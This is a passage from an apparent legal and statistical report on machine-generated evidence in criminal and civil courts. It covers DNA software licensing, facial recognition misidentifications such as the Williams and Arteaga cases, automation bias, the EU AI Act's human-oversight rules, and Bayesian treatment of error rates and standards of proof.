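An outsider normally needs a licence to run a commercial program. Roth reported in 2017 that Cybergenetics let defendants use TrueAllele for a limited time, with restrictions and without the code. That may be enough to rerun one case with different assumptions, such as four contributors instead of three, but not to study thousands of mixtures. A licence can also forbid users to take the program apart, as New Jersey's Alcotest contract did, or to publish results, including a high error rate, without the owner's consent.

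Owners have some legitimate reasons for these terms, since a careless tester could use the wrong settings and publish misleading results. But owners can respond to a bad study with a better one, while defendants cannot use research that nobody was allowed to publish. Courts could treat a refusal to license qualified researchers as a reason to doubt the program's reliability, which would not require making the code public. Roth goes further and suggests that lawmakers consider requiring open-source software in criminal trials. Open programs for analysing DNA mixtures already exist, so the technology does not depend on secrecy.

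### A conviction based on an app

The European Convention on Human Rights has no separate hearsay rule. Article 6 guarantees a fair trial, and the European Court of Human Rights considers whether the defendant could effectively challenge the evidence.

After a failed coup in 2016, Turkish prosecutors charged thousands of people with belonging to the movement of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, which Turkey regards as a terrorist organisation. Much of the evidence was data that Turkey's intelligence agency had obtained from the server of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. In 2017 a court sentenced Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, to six years and three months in prison, mainly because it found that he had used ByLock. He asked for the raw data and for an independent examination of it. The Turkish courts provided neither and did not explain why.

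In December 2017 prosecutors acknowledged that other apps had directed 11,480 phone numbers to ByLock's servers without the users' knowledge. A genuine connection record could therefore identify someone who had never opened ByLock.

In *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), the European Court's Grand Chamber held by sixteen votes to one that the trial had been unfair. It accepted that a state may sometimes have to withhold data, but found that the Turkish courts had not provided the other safeguards required to compensate. By eleven votes to six, it also found a breach of the rule against punishment without law, because the Turkish courts had treated use of the app as almost automatic proof of membership and criminal intent. A full copy of the server could not have corrected this second fault, which lay in what the judges inferred from the data.

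The judgment did not itself overturn the conviction, and in September 2024 a Turkish court retried Yalçınkaya and convicted him again. Thousands of similar applications were pending when the European Court decided his case. In *Demirhan and Others v. Türkiye* (2025), it found the same violations for 239 more applicants.

In April 2024, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled on a Berlin case in which German prosecutors were using messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone service that French police had infiltrated by a secret method. The court held that national judges must disregard such evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact. That goes further than the German rulings on speed cameras, which give drivers access to existing data but usually let a reading stand if the device saved none. But the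 court was interpreting an EU directive on evidence that one member state obtains from another, so the ruling does not directly protect a defendant whose own country's police collected the data.

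## The people between the machine and the decision-maker

A program's code can show a defendant how the program works, but not who chose the picture that went into it or which results someone chose to report. The people who select, interpret or relay a machine's output form a human filter. They can introduce mistakes or leave out facts that would expose an error, though lawmakers and companies often treat them as a safeguard, as ShotSpotter does with its human reviewers.

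| Person | What they can catch | What they can add or hide |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A blurred image, a wrong setting | An edited image, a skipped step |
| Analyst | A result that is plainly wrong | A guess that looks like a match, and the results they rejected |
| Investigator | An alibi, or a suspect who doesn't fit the other evidence | A line-up built around the machine's choice, and the fact that police used a machine at all |
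| Expert | A method that doesn't suit the case | More certainty than the tests support |
| Judge | Missing proof, an unfair procedure | Approval of a method she doesn't understand |

In a face recognition case, the first three people do most of the work, and the expert may never appear.

### From a still image to a list of names

In October 2018, cameras in a Detroit shop filmed a man stealing five watches. White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reports that facial recognition software wrongly linked the video to the driving licence photo of Robert Williams. In January 2020 police arrested Williams at his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

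A facial recognition search starts with a probe image, usually a still that an officer takes from a video. The operator may brighten it, sharpen it or change the person's expression. The program turns the face into a set of measurements, compares them with those of every face in a database, and gives each comparison a score. It then returns a candidate list of the highest-scoring faces in order. An analyst looks through the list and decides which face, if any, to send to the investigators.

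The choice of still can decide the result of a facial recognition search. *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, 2023) began with a robbery at a shop in West New York, in which a man hit an employee with a gun and took $8,950. Detectives sent a still to a state intelligence centre, which found no match and offered to try again with a better picture. The detectives instead sent the raw video to the New York Police Department, where a detective took his own still, ran a new search and returned Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Perhaps the second picture was better. But if police keep changing the picture and the database, they will eventually get a match, and a court that sees only the last search cannot tell whether the match came from a better picture or from repeated attempts.

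A full candidate list doesn't necessarily include the culprit. If the robber has never been in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. Michael King, a biometrics expert, told New Jersey's highest court in a later case that police may set a low threshold so that the list fills up.

### A search of a million faces

In face recognition, the false match rate is how often pictures of two different people score high enough to count as a match, which is a false positive. Apple advertises a rate of about one in a million for a stranger unlocking somebody's phone, which takes one comparison. Searching a database of a million faces takes a million comparisons, so the same rate would produce about one false match per search on average.

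Suppose police run many searches of a database of a million faces, and the program finds the real culprit in half of the searches. The other half fail because he is not in the database or the picture is too poor.

| False match rate | Wrong faces per search, on average | Share of all passing faces that are the culprit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 5% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 33% |
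| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 83% |

Police can reduce false matches by raising the similarity score required for a match, but they will then miss more culprits. Even with a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, about 63 percent of searches for someone who isn't in a database of a million faces will return at least one wrong face.

Facial recognition programs have become much better at finding the right person. NIST, which tests them, reported in 2018 that the best ones failed in about 0.2 percent of searches of a collection of 26.6 million photographs, compared with 4 percent in 2014, and they have improved since. Those figures come mainly from posed, well-lit pictures of people who were in the database, so they are a poor guide to how well the programs work on a grainy still of someone whose face is partly covered by a hat.

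In 2019 NIST also found that many programs produced more false matches for some groups than for others, often 10 to 100 times more when comparing two pictures. In database searches, Black women had the highest false match rates, although some of the most accurate programs showed little difference between groups. A tenfold difference would move a search up or down one row in the table.

### Choosing from the list

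Analysts are supposed to reject the wrong faces, but this is hard for anyone who doesn't know the person. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed someone else.

The following year, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on candidate lists. A commercial program made each list by searching more than a million passport pictures for the eight faces most like an applicant's. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say he was not there.

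The 24 officers who checked lists of possible matching faces in their daily work were right 48.1 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for untrained students and members of the public. Seven specialist examiners scored 69.1 percent, mainly because they picked fewer wrong faces. They overlooked the right face about as often as everyone else. Years of service made no difference, and individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 percent.

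Two-thirds of the lists showed children or teenagers, whose faces change quickly, and some of the photographs were about ten years apart. That made the test harder than some police work. But in a companion experiment with no time limit, students got only 45 percent of adult faces right, and passport photographs are far clearer than most security video. The researchers suspect that the program makes the task harder. It searches a million people for the ones who look most like the target, so the analyst has to tell apart faces that are unusually easy to confuse.

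The order of the candidates on a list, or the scores beside them, can also influence an analyst. Relying too heavily on a machine's output is called automation bias. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, studied it in fingerprint examiners, who also work from computer-generated lists. Dror and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2012. The researchers added 160 test marks to the normal casework of 23 experienced examiners, who did not know they were in a study. Each mark came with 10 or 20 candidates, and the true match was at the top of the list, near the top, near the bottom, at the bottom or missing. The examiners made 55,200 comparisons.

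Participants failed to identify the true match 27 percent of the time. Overall, they missed about 26 percent of matches whether the match was at the top or the bottom of the list. Position mattered only when they worked quickly, when they were more likely to miss a match that was not in first place. In a second experiment, changing the computer's scores had no effect.

The examiners also made 49 false identifications, mostly of the first or second candidate. They may have deferred to the computer, or the prints it ranked highest may simply have looked most like the mark. A fairer test is the false identifications they made when the true match was also on the list. There were four of these in the 20-candidate lists, and each time the examiner picked somebody ranked above the true match. Four errors are too few to settle whether the ranking or the resemblance misled them. The study is stronger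 evidence that hurried examiners rely on the order of a list than that all examiners do.

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 members of the public compared a picture of a criminal with three candidates, none of whom was the right person. In one task, the candidates had randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest confidence score as most like the criminal, at 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest. But they picked all three as the culprit about equally often.

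In the other task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes before. Of the participants who picked someone, 51 percent picked him, about twice as many as picked either of the others. The two tasks used faces of different races, so comparing them cannot show that a criminal record is more persuasive than a score. Most participants also failed an attention check. The result is still a useful warning about criminal records, because police databases often consist of mugshots, and an analyst who can open a candidate's file will see his record.

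Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores and personal details, shuffling the candidate list, and having a second person check the choice without knowing the first person's decision. They also recommend adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who died before it. An analyst who picks one of those faces has clearly made a mistake. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes a police fingerprint unit that already hides names from its examiners and has considered removing the scores and shuffling the candidates.

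### Why the line-up is a weak check

Investigators usually put the analyst's choice into a photo line-up with pictures of other people, known as fillers, and show it to a witness. If the witness picks the suspect, investigators seem to have two independent pieces of evidence. In Williams's case they did not, because the person who picked him from six photographs was a security contractor who had never seen the thief. She had only watched the video, so she was repeating by eye the comparison the program had already made.

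Arteaga's witnesses had at least seen the robber. The employee the robber attacked picked Arteaga's picture three weeks later. The shop's manager, who remembered a nervous customer from the same day, picked it too, but she had watched the video two or three times before she saw the photographs. A detective asked both women whether they were "one hundred percent" sure, although witnesses are supposed to describe their confidence in their own words.

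A program can mislead a genuine eyewitness by finding a suspect who closely resembles the robber. Suppose 100 witnesses look at six photographs, none of which shows the robber, and 40 of them pick somebody. If all six men look equally like the robber, about seven witnesses will pick the suspect. But if the suspect is the closest likeness in a database of a million, and the other five merely share his age and build, 24 of the 40 might pick him. Suppose also that 60 of 100 witnesses would pick the real robber if he were there. The likelihood ratio for picking the suspect is then 60 divided by about seven, or 9, in the first line-up. In the second it is 60 divided by 24, or 2.5, even though the witness may be just as honest and certain.

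The Appellate Division wrote in *Arteaga* that a line-up built around a mistaken match leaves the witness "with no actual perpetrator to choose". It still agreed with the trial judge that the jury could hear both identifications. In New Jersey, the reason police suspected someone is not part of the test for whether a line-up was fair.

### What the jury hears

The prosecution planned to prove Arteaga's identity through the two women's testimony alone. The jury could have heard them identify him confidently without learning that they had been shown his picture because of a computer search. Rule 702 and the redrafted Rule 707 would not help in such a case, since both apply only to evidence that a party offers, and prosecutors don't have to offer the search as evidence.

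Some judges see no problem in this. *Witness-Washing* (2025), a law review article, quotes a Maryland appeals court's view that reliability does not matter because "the computerized identification is not ultimately evidence in court". Arteaga's trial judge similarly reasoned that the software had only produced a photograph resembling the robber, and that the witnesses' choices justified the arrest. Her argument would be good if the witnesses had chosen independently of the software. But when a case begins with a face search, the software and the witnesses may both have found only a resemblance.

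Arteaga said he had never been to New Jersey, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). He asked the State for thirteen items, including the original and edited probe images, the program's error rates and source code, the analyst's notes and training, and details of the database. The State provided two, one of which was the list of the ten highest-ranked candidates with their scores. The appeals court ordered it to provide the rest, holding that Arteaga needed them to challenge the witnesses and the investigation, and to look for other suspects.

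In June 2026, New Jersey's Supreme Court narrowed this ruling in *State v. Tybear Miles* (New Jersey Supreme Court, 2026). After a fatal shooting in Jersey City, an informant watched video recorded two blocks away and identified a man in it as "Fat Daddy". Police ran the man's Instagram picture through face recognition. One search ranked Tybear Miles eighth of ten candidates, and another returned five different pictures of him as its top five results. The State Police had no record of either request, and the public defender's office said it was unclear where the results had come from.

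The court unanimously refused to treat the thirteen items as a checklist for every case. The State had to identify the program, its version, its operator and its database, and to disclose how police had used it, including the probe image, any edits and the other candidates. It did not have to hand over the source code unless Miles first showed a particular need for it. His lawyer had admitted not knowing whether the code would help. *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026), by EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, emphasises that the court considered the basic information the minimum for a fair trial in most cases.

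This seems a sensible place to draw the line for face recognition. A defendant can learn more from an edited probe image, or from seven candidates who ranked above him, than from code that few experts could check against a single blurred picture. The ruling is weaker on error rates, because the court specified only publicly available documents, and published tests rarely use pictures like the one in the case.

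In *Miles*, people also added something the machine could not. Miles's sister and former girlfriend identified him in stills from a shop's camera, and people are much better at recognising faces they know than those of strangers. Their identification would be strong evidence even if the search had been worthless. But it placed him near the victim about ninety minutes before the shooting, with several other men, and nobody identified him as the gunman.

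Jurors may not hear about a search even when it has been disclosed to the defence. A defence lawyer who tells them that a computer picked her client out of a mugshot database also tells them that police have arrested him before. Some jurors may also take the computer's choice as extra proof of guilt. She may therefore decide not to mention the search, in which case the jury will hear only the eyewitness's identification.

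### Detroit's new rules

Detroit police had no specific policy on face recognition when they investigated Williams. He sued in 2021. The ACLU, which represented him, says on its *Williams v. City of Detroit* page that the detective left important facts out of his application for an arrest warrant and so misled the magistrate who approved it. The city settled, so no court decided whether that was true. The allegation shows the limits of a magistrate's check on police, since a magistrate who reads only the detective's summary can't question what it omits.

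The city paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to change its procedures. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) requires analysts and investigators to fill in set forms for every search, and puts into effect new directives on face recognition and line-ups. According to ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, police may not hold a line-up based solely on a face recognition lead, and analysts must disclose anything that made a search less reliable. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that police and prosecutors must tell defence lawyers when they have used the technology, and that a federal court can enforce the terms for four years. The city must also audit its cases back to 2017, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*.

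The ban on line-ups is probably the most important term. It requires investigators to find evidence other than a resemblance, such as phone records or a licence plate, before they ask a witness to confirm the match.

Milder measures had already failed. After Williams's arrest, the department adopted a policy with three independent sign-offs. Metro Times reports that under this policy a match could serve only as a tip and never as the sole basis for an arrest. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face search and a photo line-up. Prosecutors dropped the charge. In a letter to the state police, the ACLU of Maryland, which campaigns against the technology, says that in most known wrongful arrests, officers had been told that a match was only a lead and arrested the person anyway. The Detroit cases support its point.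 An officer can comply with such a warning by getting a witness to pick the same face.

### What jurors and judges can judge

When a machine's conclusion reaches the jury, an expert usually explains it. Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025), in *The Message or the Messenger*, ran three experiments in which 1,853 mock jurors considered testimony about DNA left by touch. The only consistent predictor of whether jurors followed the expert was how satisfying they found the explanation. The expert's degree, gender and personal contact with the evidence had no consistent influence on verdicts. In earlier experiments summarised by the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, a forensic scientist's experience impressed mock jurors more than validation of the method did, but did not seem to change their verdicts.

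Jurors are often right to trust an expert who explains things clearly, but a fluent expert could also win their trust with an untested program, as Cybercheck's founder may have done at Adarus Black's trial.

Studies of how jurors react to AI are few and small. In *Hypothetical Courtroom* (2026), a student project at the University of Lynchburg, mock jurors lost confidence in an expert once they learned that the expert had used AI. This loss of confidence might protect a defendant from a bad program, but it would also count against an expert who used a good one. *Artificial Intelligence and Jury Decision Making* (2025), a student project in Texas, set out to compare trials in which the main evidence was an eyewitness, face recognition or other physical evidence. For cases like Arteaga's, a more useful experiment would give every juror the same eyewitness and tell only half of them that software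 had chosen the suspect.

Explaining a specific weakness can change jurors' minds. In experiments on eyewitness evidence, mock jurors thought a suspect less likely to be guilty after an expert explained how a change in appearance harms identifications. But when Athan Papailiou, David Yokum and Christopher Robertson tested New Jersey's detailed jury instruction on eyewitnesses in 2015, mock jurors who received it convicted less often, and the drop was no smaller for strong identifications than for weak ones. A general caution that "AI can make mistakes" would probably not help jurors tell the two apart either. They need facts that bear on the strength of the particular identification, such as the candidate's rank or the quality of the still.

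Judges are supposed to keep unreliable methods from the jury. In 2001 Sophia Gatowski and colleagues published a survey of 400 American state judges, most of whom considered the *Daubert* factors useful. Only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of error rates, or of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof. In an experiment published in 2000, Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff asked Florida judges whether they would admit a psychological study. Serious design flaws, such as a missing control group, had little effect on their answers.

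Both studies are more than twenty years old, and neither involved a computer program. Judges now have more training and better guidance. But machine learning doesn't make a missing control group or an unsuitable error rate easier to spot, so a judge is likely to depend on the opposing side to point out such flaws. A defendant who doesn't know about a search, or can't afford an expert, cannot do that.

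### Europe's second pair of eyes

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on human oversight. It classes several kinds of AI as high-risk, including systems that identify people remotely by their faces, help police or prosecutors evaluate the reliability of evidence, or help judges research and interpret facts and law. Their makers must manage risks, test the systems, keep logs and design them for human oversight. Article 14 explicitly requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias.

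Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, nobody may act on a remote biometric identification match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 26(10), which covers searches of recorded video, also bars police from making a decision based solely on the system's output if it would have an adverse legal effect on someone.

The two-person rule has gaps. National or EU law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider the check disproportionate. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, allow the person operating the system to be one of the two. The Act requires the checks to be separate but does not expressly bar the second person from knowing the first one's answer.

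Even fully independent checkers can make the same mistakes. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 wrong faces. A hundred of them are close lookalikes, which fool a checker 64 percent of the time, and the other 900 fool a checker 4 percent of the time. One checker would wrongly confirm 100 faces (64 lookalikes and 36 others), or 10 percent. If errors fell at random, the two error rates could be multiplied, and a second checker would reduce this to ten. But both checkers would find the same lookalikes difficult, so about 42 faces would still get through. The second check is still worthwhile, but it gives much less protection than multiplying the rates suggests. Face searches make the problem worse because they are designed to find lookalikes.

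Under the Act as originally adopted, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Systems in use before the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities, including the police, must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

The Act also does not make evidence inadmissible when somebody ignores these rules. National law decides admissibility, so a German or French judge would normally consider a missing second check when deciding how much weight to give the match.

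A second person protects a suspect best by checking something other than the face. Two trained examiners might well have agreed that Porcha Woodruff resembled the woman in the carjacking video. But Woodruff was heavily pregnant, and an officer who asked whether the woman in the video was too would not have needed to compare their faces.

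## How the quality of evidence interacts with the standard of proof

An officer who checked whether the woman in the carjacking video was pregnant would have had a second piece of evidence besides the face match. Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, can be used to combine such evidence and see whether it meets the standard of proof.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The prior odds are the odds before the decision-maker considers a piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards:

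posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

*How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* (Thompson, Taroni and Aitken, 2003) gives an example in which other evidence suggests a 20 percent chance that a suspect left a stain, and a laboratory then reports that his DNA matches it. The laboratory would certainly report a match if he left the stain, and would do so one time in 1,000 if he did not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,000, which raises the odds that he left the stain from 0.25 to 250, a probability of 250/251, or 99.6 percent.

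### What each standard demands

Suppose a claim has probability *p* of being true. If the court accepts it, the court is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, at a cost of C_fp (the cost of a false positive). If the court rejects it, the court is wrong with probability *p*, at a cost of C_fn (the cost of a false negative). Accepting the claim has the lower expected cost when *p* × C_fn is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_fp, which is the case when *p* exceeds

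p* = C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, the usual civil standard. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. This ratio comes from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Thomas Starkie, a later English writer, preferred a ratio of ninety-nine, which gives a threshold of 99 percent. Thompson and colleagues use both ratios to interpret their results but do not suggest that courts adopt either.

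### A match of one in a billion

Suppose police search a DNA database and find a single match to a crime scene sample. The laboratory says that one person in a billion has this profile. That figure covers only coincidence. The laboratory or its software can also report a match by mistake, after somebody swaps two samples, contaminates one or misreads the result. Suppose it does so in one of every 1,000 comparisons between people whose profiles differ. Thompson and colleagues combine the two risks:

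likelihood ratio = 1 / [RMP + FPP × (1 − RMP)]

The random match probability (RMP) here is one in a billion, and the false positive probability (FPP) is one in 1,000. The RMP is so much smaller than the FPP that it barely affects the likelihood ratio, which is about 1,000.

Suppose also that there is no other evidence and that 10,000 other men could equally well have left the sample. The prior odds are 1 to 10,000, so the posterior odds are 1 to 10, a probability of about 9 percent. If the laboratory tested all 10,001 men, it would report a match for the real source and for about ten others. Even if only one person in a trillion shared the profile, the probability would barely change. Cutting the error rate to one in 100,000 would raise it to about 91 percent.

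Thompson and colleagues call the usual mistake here the false positive fallacy. People hear that a laboratory wrongly reports a match only once in 1,000 comparisons and conclude that a reported match is 99.9 percent certain to be right. They overlook how unlikely a match was beforehand, just as someone might overlook how rare theft is when shop accounts show a shortfall.

The error rate has to be lower when the standard of proof is higher or the other evidence is weaker. For a very rare profile, the highest acceptable error rate is roughly the prior odds divided by the odds the standard requires.

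| Prior odds, from the other evidence | More likely than not | Ten-to-one standard | Ninety-nine-to-one standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990,000 |
| 1 to 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 2 to 1 | Already met | 1 in 5 | About 1 in 50 |

A laboratory error rate of one in 1,000 comparisons is therefore low enough when police already have a strong suspect, but far too high when they found him by searching a database.

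Laboratory errors can produce false DNA matches. In 1993 a jury in Tulsa, Oklahoma, convicted Timothy Durham of raping an eleven-year-old girl, although eleven witnesses placed him in another state. The laboratory had not fully separated the girl's DNA from the rapist's, and it mistook the mixture for one man's profile, which matched Durham's. Later tests excluded him, and he left prison in 1997.

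The right error rate for a given case is harder to find. When Thompson and colleagues wrote, commentators estimated the general rate of false matches at between one in 100 and one in 1,000. But in most tests of laboratories, analysts knew they were being tested, and the samples may have been easier than those in real cases. The rate may be lower in a database search, because laboratories usually handle the two samples at different times and often in different buildings, which makes a swap less likely. Analysts can still misread a result, as happened in Durham's case.

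### Two sensors with one power supply

A second test helps resolve doubt about the first only to the extent that their errors are independent. If a sample was contaminated before the laboratory divided it, the second test will repeat the first one's error.

Suppose two sensors on a warehouse door both report that someone opened it on Sunday night. Each always detects a real opening and gives a false report on 1 percent of nights when the door stays shut. If their faults are unrelated, both will give a false report on one such night in 10,000, so the likelihood ratio is 10,000.

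Now suppose the sensors share a power supply, and a drop in voltage sets off both on 0.2 percent of nights. The rest of each sensor's false reports, about 0.8 percent, have separate causes. Both sensors therefore give false reports on about 0.206 percent of nights (0.2 percent from the shared fault and 0.006 percent by coincidence), and the combined likelihood ratio falls to about 485. When one sensor gives a false report, the other also does about a fifth of the time, so the second sensor's report multiplies the odds by about five instead of 100.

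If only a certain employee could have opened the door, and other evidence puts the odds that he did at 1 to 100, the unrelated sensors would raise the probability to 99 percent and the linked ones to 83 percent. A probability of 83 percent would be enough for his employer to win a civil claim but would not meet the ten-to-one criminal standard. Adding more sensors on the same power supply could never push the likelihood ratio above 500. A cheap camera with its own battery would multiply the ratio by ten, even if it gave false alarms on a tenth of nights.

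The four readings of New Jersey's breath tester, and the DNA programs that agreed in Hunter Anderson's case, had the same weakness, because their agreement could come from a shared source of error. An opponent should ask what two machines that agree have in common, such as a clock, a calibration or an input file.

### The blue bus

Courts do not accept the threshold formula's implication that a high enough probability should always win the case. Early on 6 January 1941 a bus crowded Betty Smith's car off the road in Winthrop, Massachusetts, and she hit a parked car. According to *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), the bus did not stop and she saw no identifying marks. Rapid Transit ran the only licensed bus line on the street, but in 1945 the state's highest court refused to let a jury find the company liable on mathematical chances alone.

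Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced the Blue Bus case to philosophy in 1986. In the version in *Merely Statistical Evidence and the Principle of Indifference*, the Blue Bus company runs 80 of the 100 buses on a route and the Red Bus company runs 20. One of the buses hits a pedestrian, and the only witness cannot say which company owned it. The probability that it was a Blue bus is 80 percent, yet most people think a court should not hold Blue liable.

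Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, argues that the injured person should win. In 100 such accidents, always holding Blue liable would be wrong 20 times, while always letting it off would be wrong 80 times. But Blue would then pay for all 100 accidents and Red for none, so Red would have little reason to train its drivers.

A court would readily accept an eyewitness who said the bus was blue, even if such witnesses were right only 80 percent of the time. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* notes that eyewitness and statistical evidence still seem different when they make liability equally probable. In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed an explanation they called sensitivity. If the bus had been red, the witness would probably have said so, but the fleet evidence would have been the same, because Blue would still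 have run 80 of the 100 buses.

Sensitivity helps to sort machine evidence. A speed camera's reading is sensitive because it depends on the car's speed. A fraud program that flags a claimant because of his age and postcode would flag him whether or not he had lied, so its output is more like the fleet share. A DNA match is sensitive too, since the laboratory would almost certainly have excluded a man who did not leave the sample. But sensitivity is not enough by itself, since the match in the database example was sensitive and still left a probability of only 9 percent.

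According to the philosopher Lewis Ross, almost all recent theories reject bare statistics in both civil and criminal cases, though some make an exception for DNA because its chance of error is so small. That exception is less safe than it looks, because the small figure is usually the chance of a coincidental match, and the chance of a laboratory error can be a million times larger. Ross also asks, as Enoch and his co-authors themselves did, why courts should care about a property like sensitivity if doing so leads to more wrong verdicts.

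### How much evidence there is

One answer is that the fleet share is only a small part of the evidence a court could have had. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the "weight" of the evidence, meaning the amount of relevant evidence. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds to the weight. Courts use "weight" differently, so "completeness" is a clearer word for Keynes's idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* also distinguishes completeness from probative value, which is how strongly evidence points one way.

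Several legal theorists have built on the distinction. In 1977 L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The chance that any one spectator had sneaked in is 50.1 percent, so on a simple reading of the civil standard the organisers could sue every spectator and win. Cohen argued that proof should depend on how many ways of being wrong the evidence has ruled out. Alex Stein argued in 2005 that a court should not find against someone unless the case against them has survived testing against the particular facts. Dale Nance's *The Burdens of Proof* (2016) treats the amount of evidence as a separate requirement from how strongly it favours one side. The amount is the same for both sides' accounts, because it depends only on how much evidence the court has considered.

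Suppose the two bus companies keep GPS logs and nobody has asked for them. The probability is still 80 percent, but the logs could move it close to zero or 100, so a court has good reason to wait. If instead a fire destroyed the logs and the pedestrian has looked everywhere else, the same 80 percent rests on all the evidence anybody could obtain. A court that requires only reasonably complete evidence could then find for her, but her claim would probably still fail Stein's test, because none of the evidence concerns the particular bus.

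The same distinction applies to machine readings. A speed reading with its raw data and calibration record may be no more likely to be correct than a bare reading, but fewer unexamined facts could overturn it. There is no agreed scale for completeness, so a court has to decide what a careful party would have collected in the circumstances, which depends on what collecting it would cost.

### Who can produce the evidence more cheaply

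Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, ask how a court can settle a dispute at the lowest cost. They use "burden of proof" for what this report calls the evidential burden. In their model, both parties know what the evidence shows. The party with the burden presents it only if it helps him, and the other party never needs to present anything. The court should therefore put the burden on the claimant if

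probability the claim is true × claimant's cost of proving it < probability it is false × defendant's cost of disproving it

Suppose a customer says that a company's billing program overcharged him, and that such complaints are right 10 percent of the time. He would have to pay an expert £5,000 to prove a fault, while the company could prove the bill correct from its own logs for £400. Putting the burden on the customer costs £500 on average (10 percent of £5,000), and putting it on the company costs £360 (90 percent of £400), so the company should carry it. If the customer could prove a fault for £3,000, he should carry it instead, at an average cost of £300. When a tenth of complaints are right, the burden should move to the company only if the customer's costs are more than nine times the company's.

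The model gives some support to the English presumption that computers work, if faults are rare and both sides can investigate at similar cost. It also explains two rules for cases where one party has the records. Many courts presume that a warehouse keeper caused the damage to goods in his care, and US taxpayers usually have to disprove a tax authority's claim about their own finances.

Two of the model's assumptions fit machine evidence badly. The first is that a party knows what the evidence contains when deciding whether to pay for it, but the subpostmasters did not know what was in Fujitsu's error log. The second is that evidence is cheap compared with what is at stake, but a driver will not pay for an expert to contest an 80-euro fine. If he has the burden, he loses whether or not the camera was right. Both problems make the case for putting the burden on the operator stronger than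 the formula suggests.

The burden of proof can also affect what evidence exists. In *Presumption of Negligence*, Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2015) propose putting the burden on the party who can best invest in evidence technology, among other conditions. Economists disagree about how the burden affects how carefully people behave. In *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, Sanchirico (2008) finds that when a dispute is about one party's conduct, putting the burden on the other party gives the strongest incentive to behave well. In *Do presumptions of negligence incentivize optimal precautions?*, Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2022) find that presuming negligence makes people more careful when claimants have trouble proving their case. This last result is more relevant to machines, because claimants who lack the operator's data usually have that trouble.

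### A standard chosen for its effects

The formula for p* compares the harms of the two possible mistakes about a person already in court. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) argues that this is the wrong approach for most of the law, because the standard also affects what people do before anyone goes to court. A lower standard deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones that courts might confuse with them. Kaplow would set the standard by weighing those two effects, and he finds that the resulting standard has almost nothing to do with whether guilt is more likely than not. On this approach, weak evidence should be enough if an act does great harm, is easy to deter and is seldom confused with anything useful.

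Kaplow also shows that a stricter standard can increase the number of innocent people found liable. Suppose police investigate 1,000 thefts a year, each investigation brings one innocent person to court, and courts wrongly convict 5 percent of them, or 50 people. A stricter standard cuts the rate to 3 percent, but more thieves go free and thefts double. Courts then wrongly convict 3 percent of 2,000 innocent people, or 60. Thefts might rise by much less, and Kaplow concedes that the evidence needed to set standards his way is not readily available.

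Kaplow finds no rule that more accurate machines justify a lower standard of proof. A more accurate speed camera catches more speeders, so there is less to gain from deterring the rest, which favours a higher standard. But it also fines fewer careful drivers, so relaxing the standard would do less harm, which favours a lower one. He concludes that accuracy is valuable whatever the standard, because it increases deterrence and spares innocent people.

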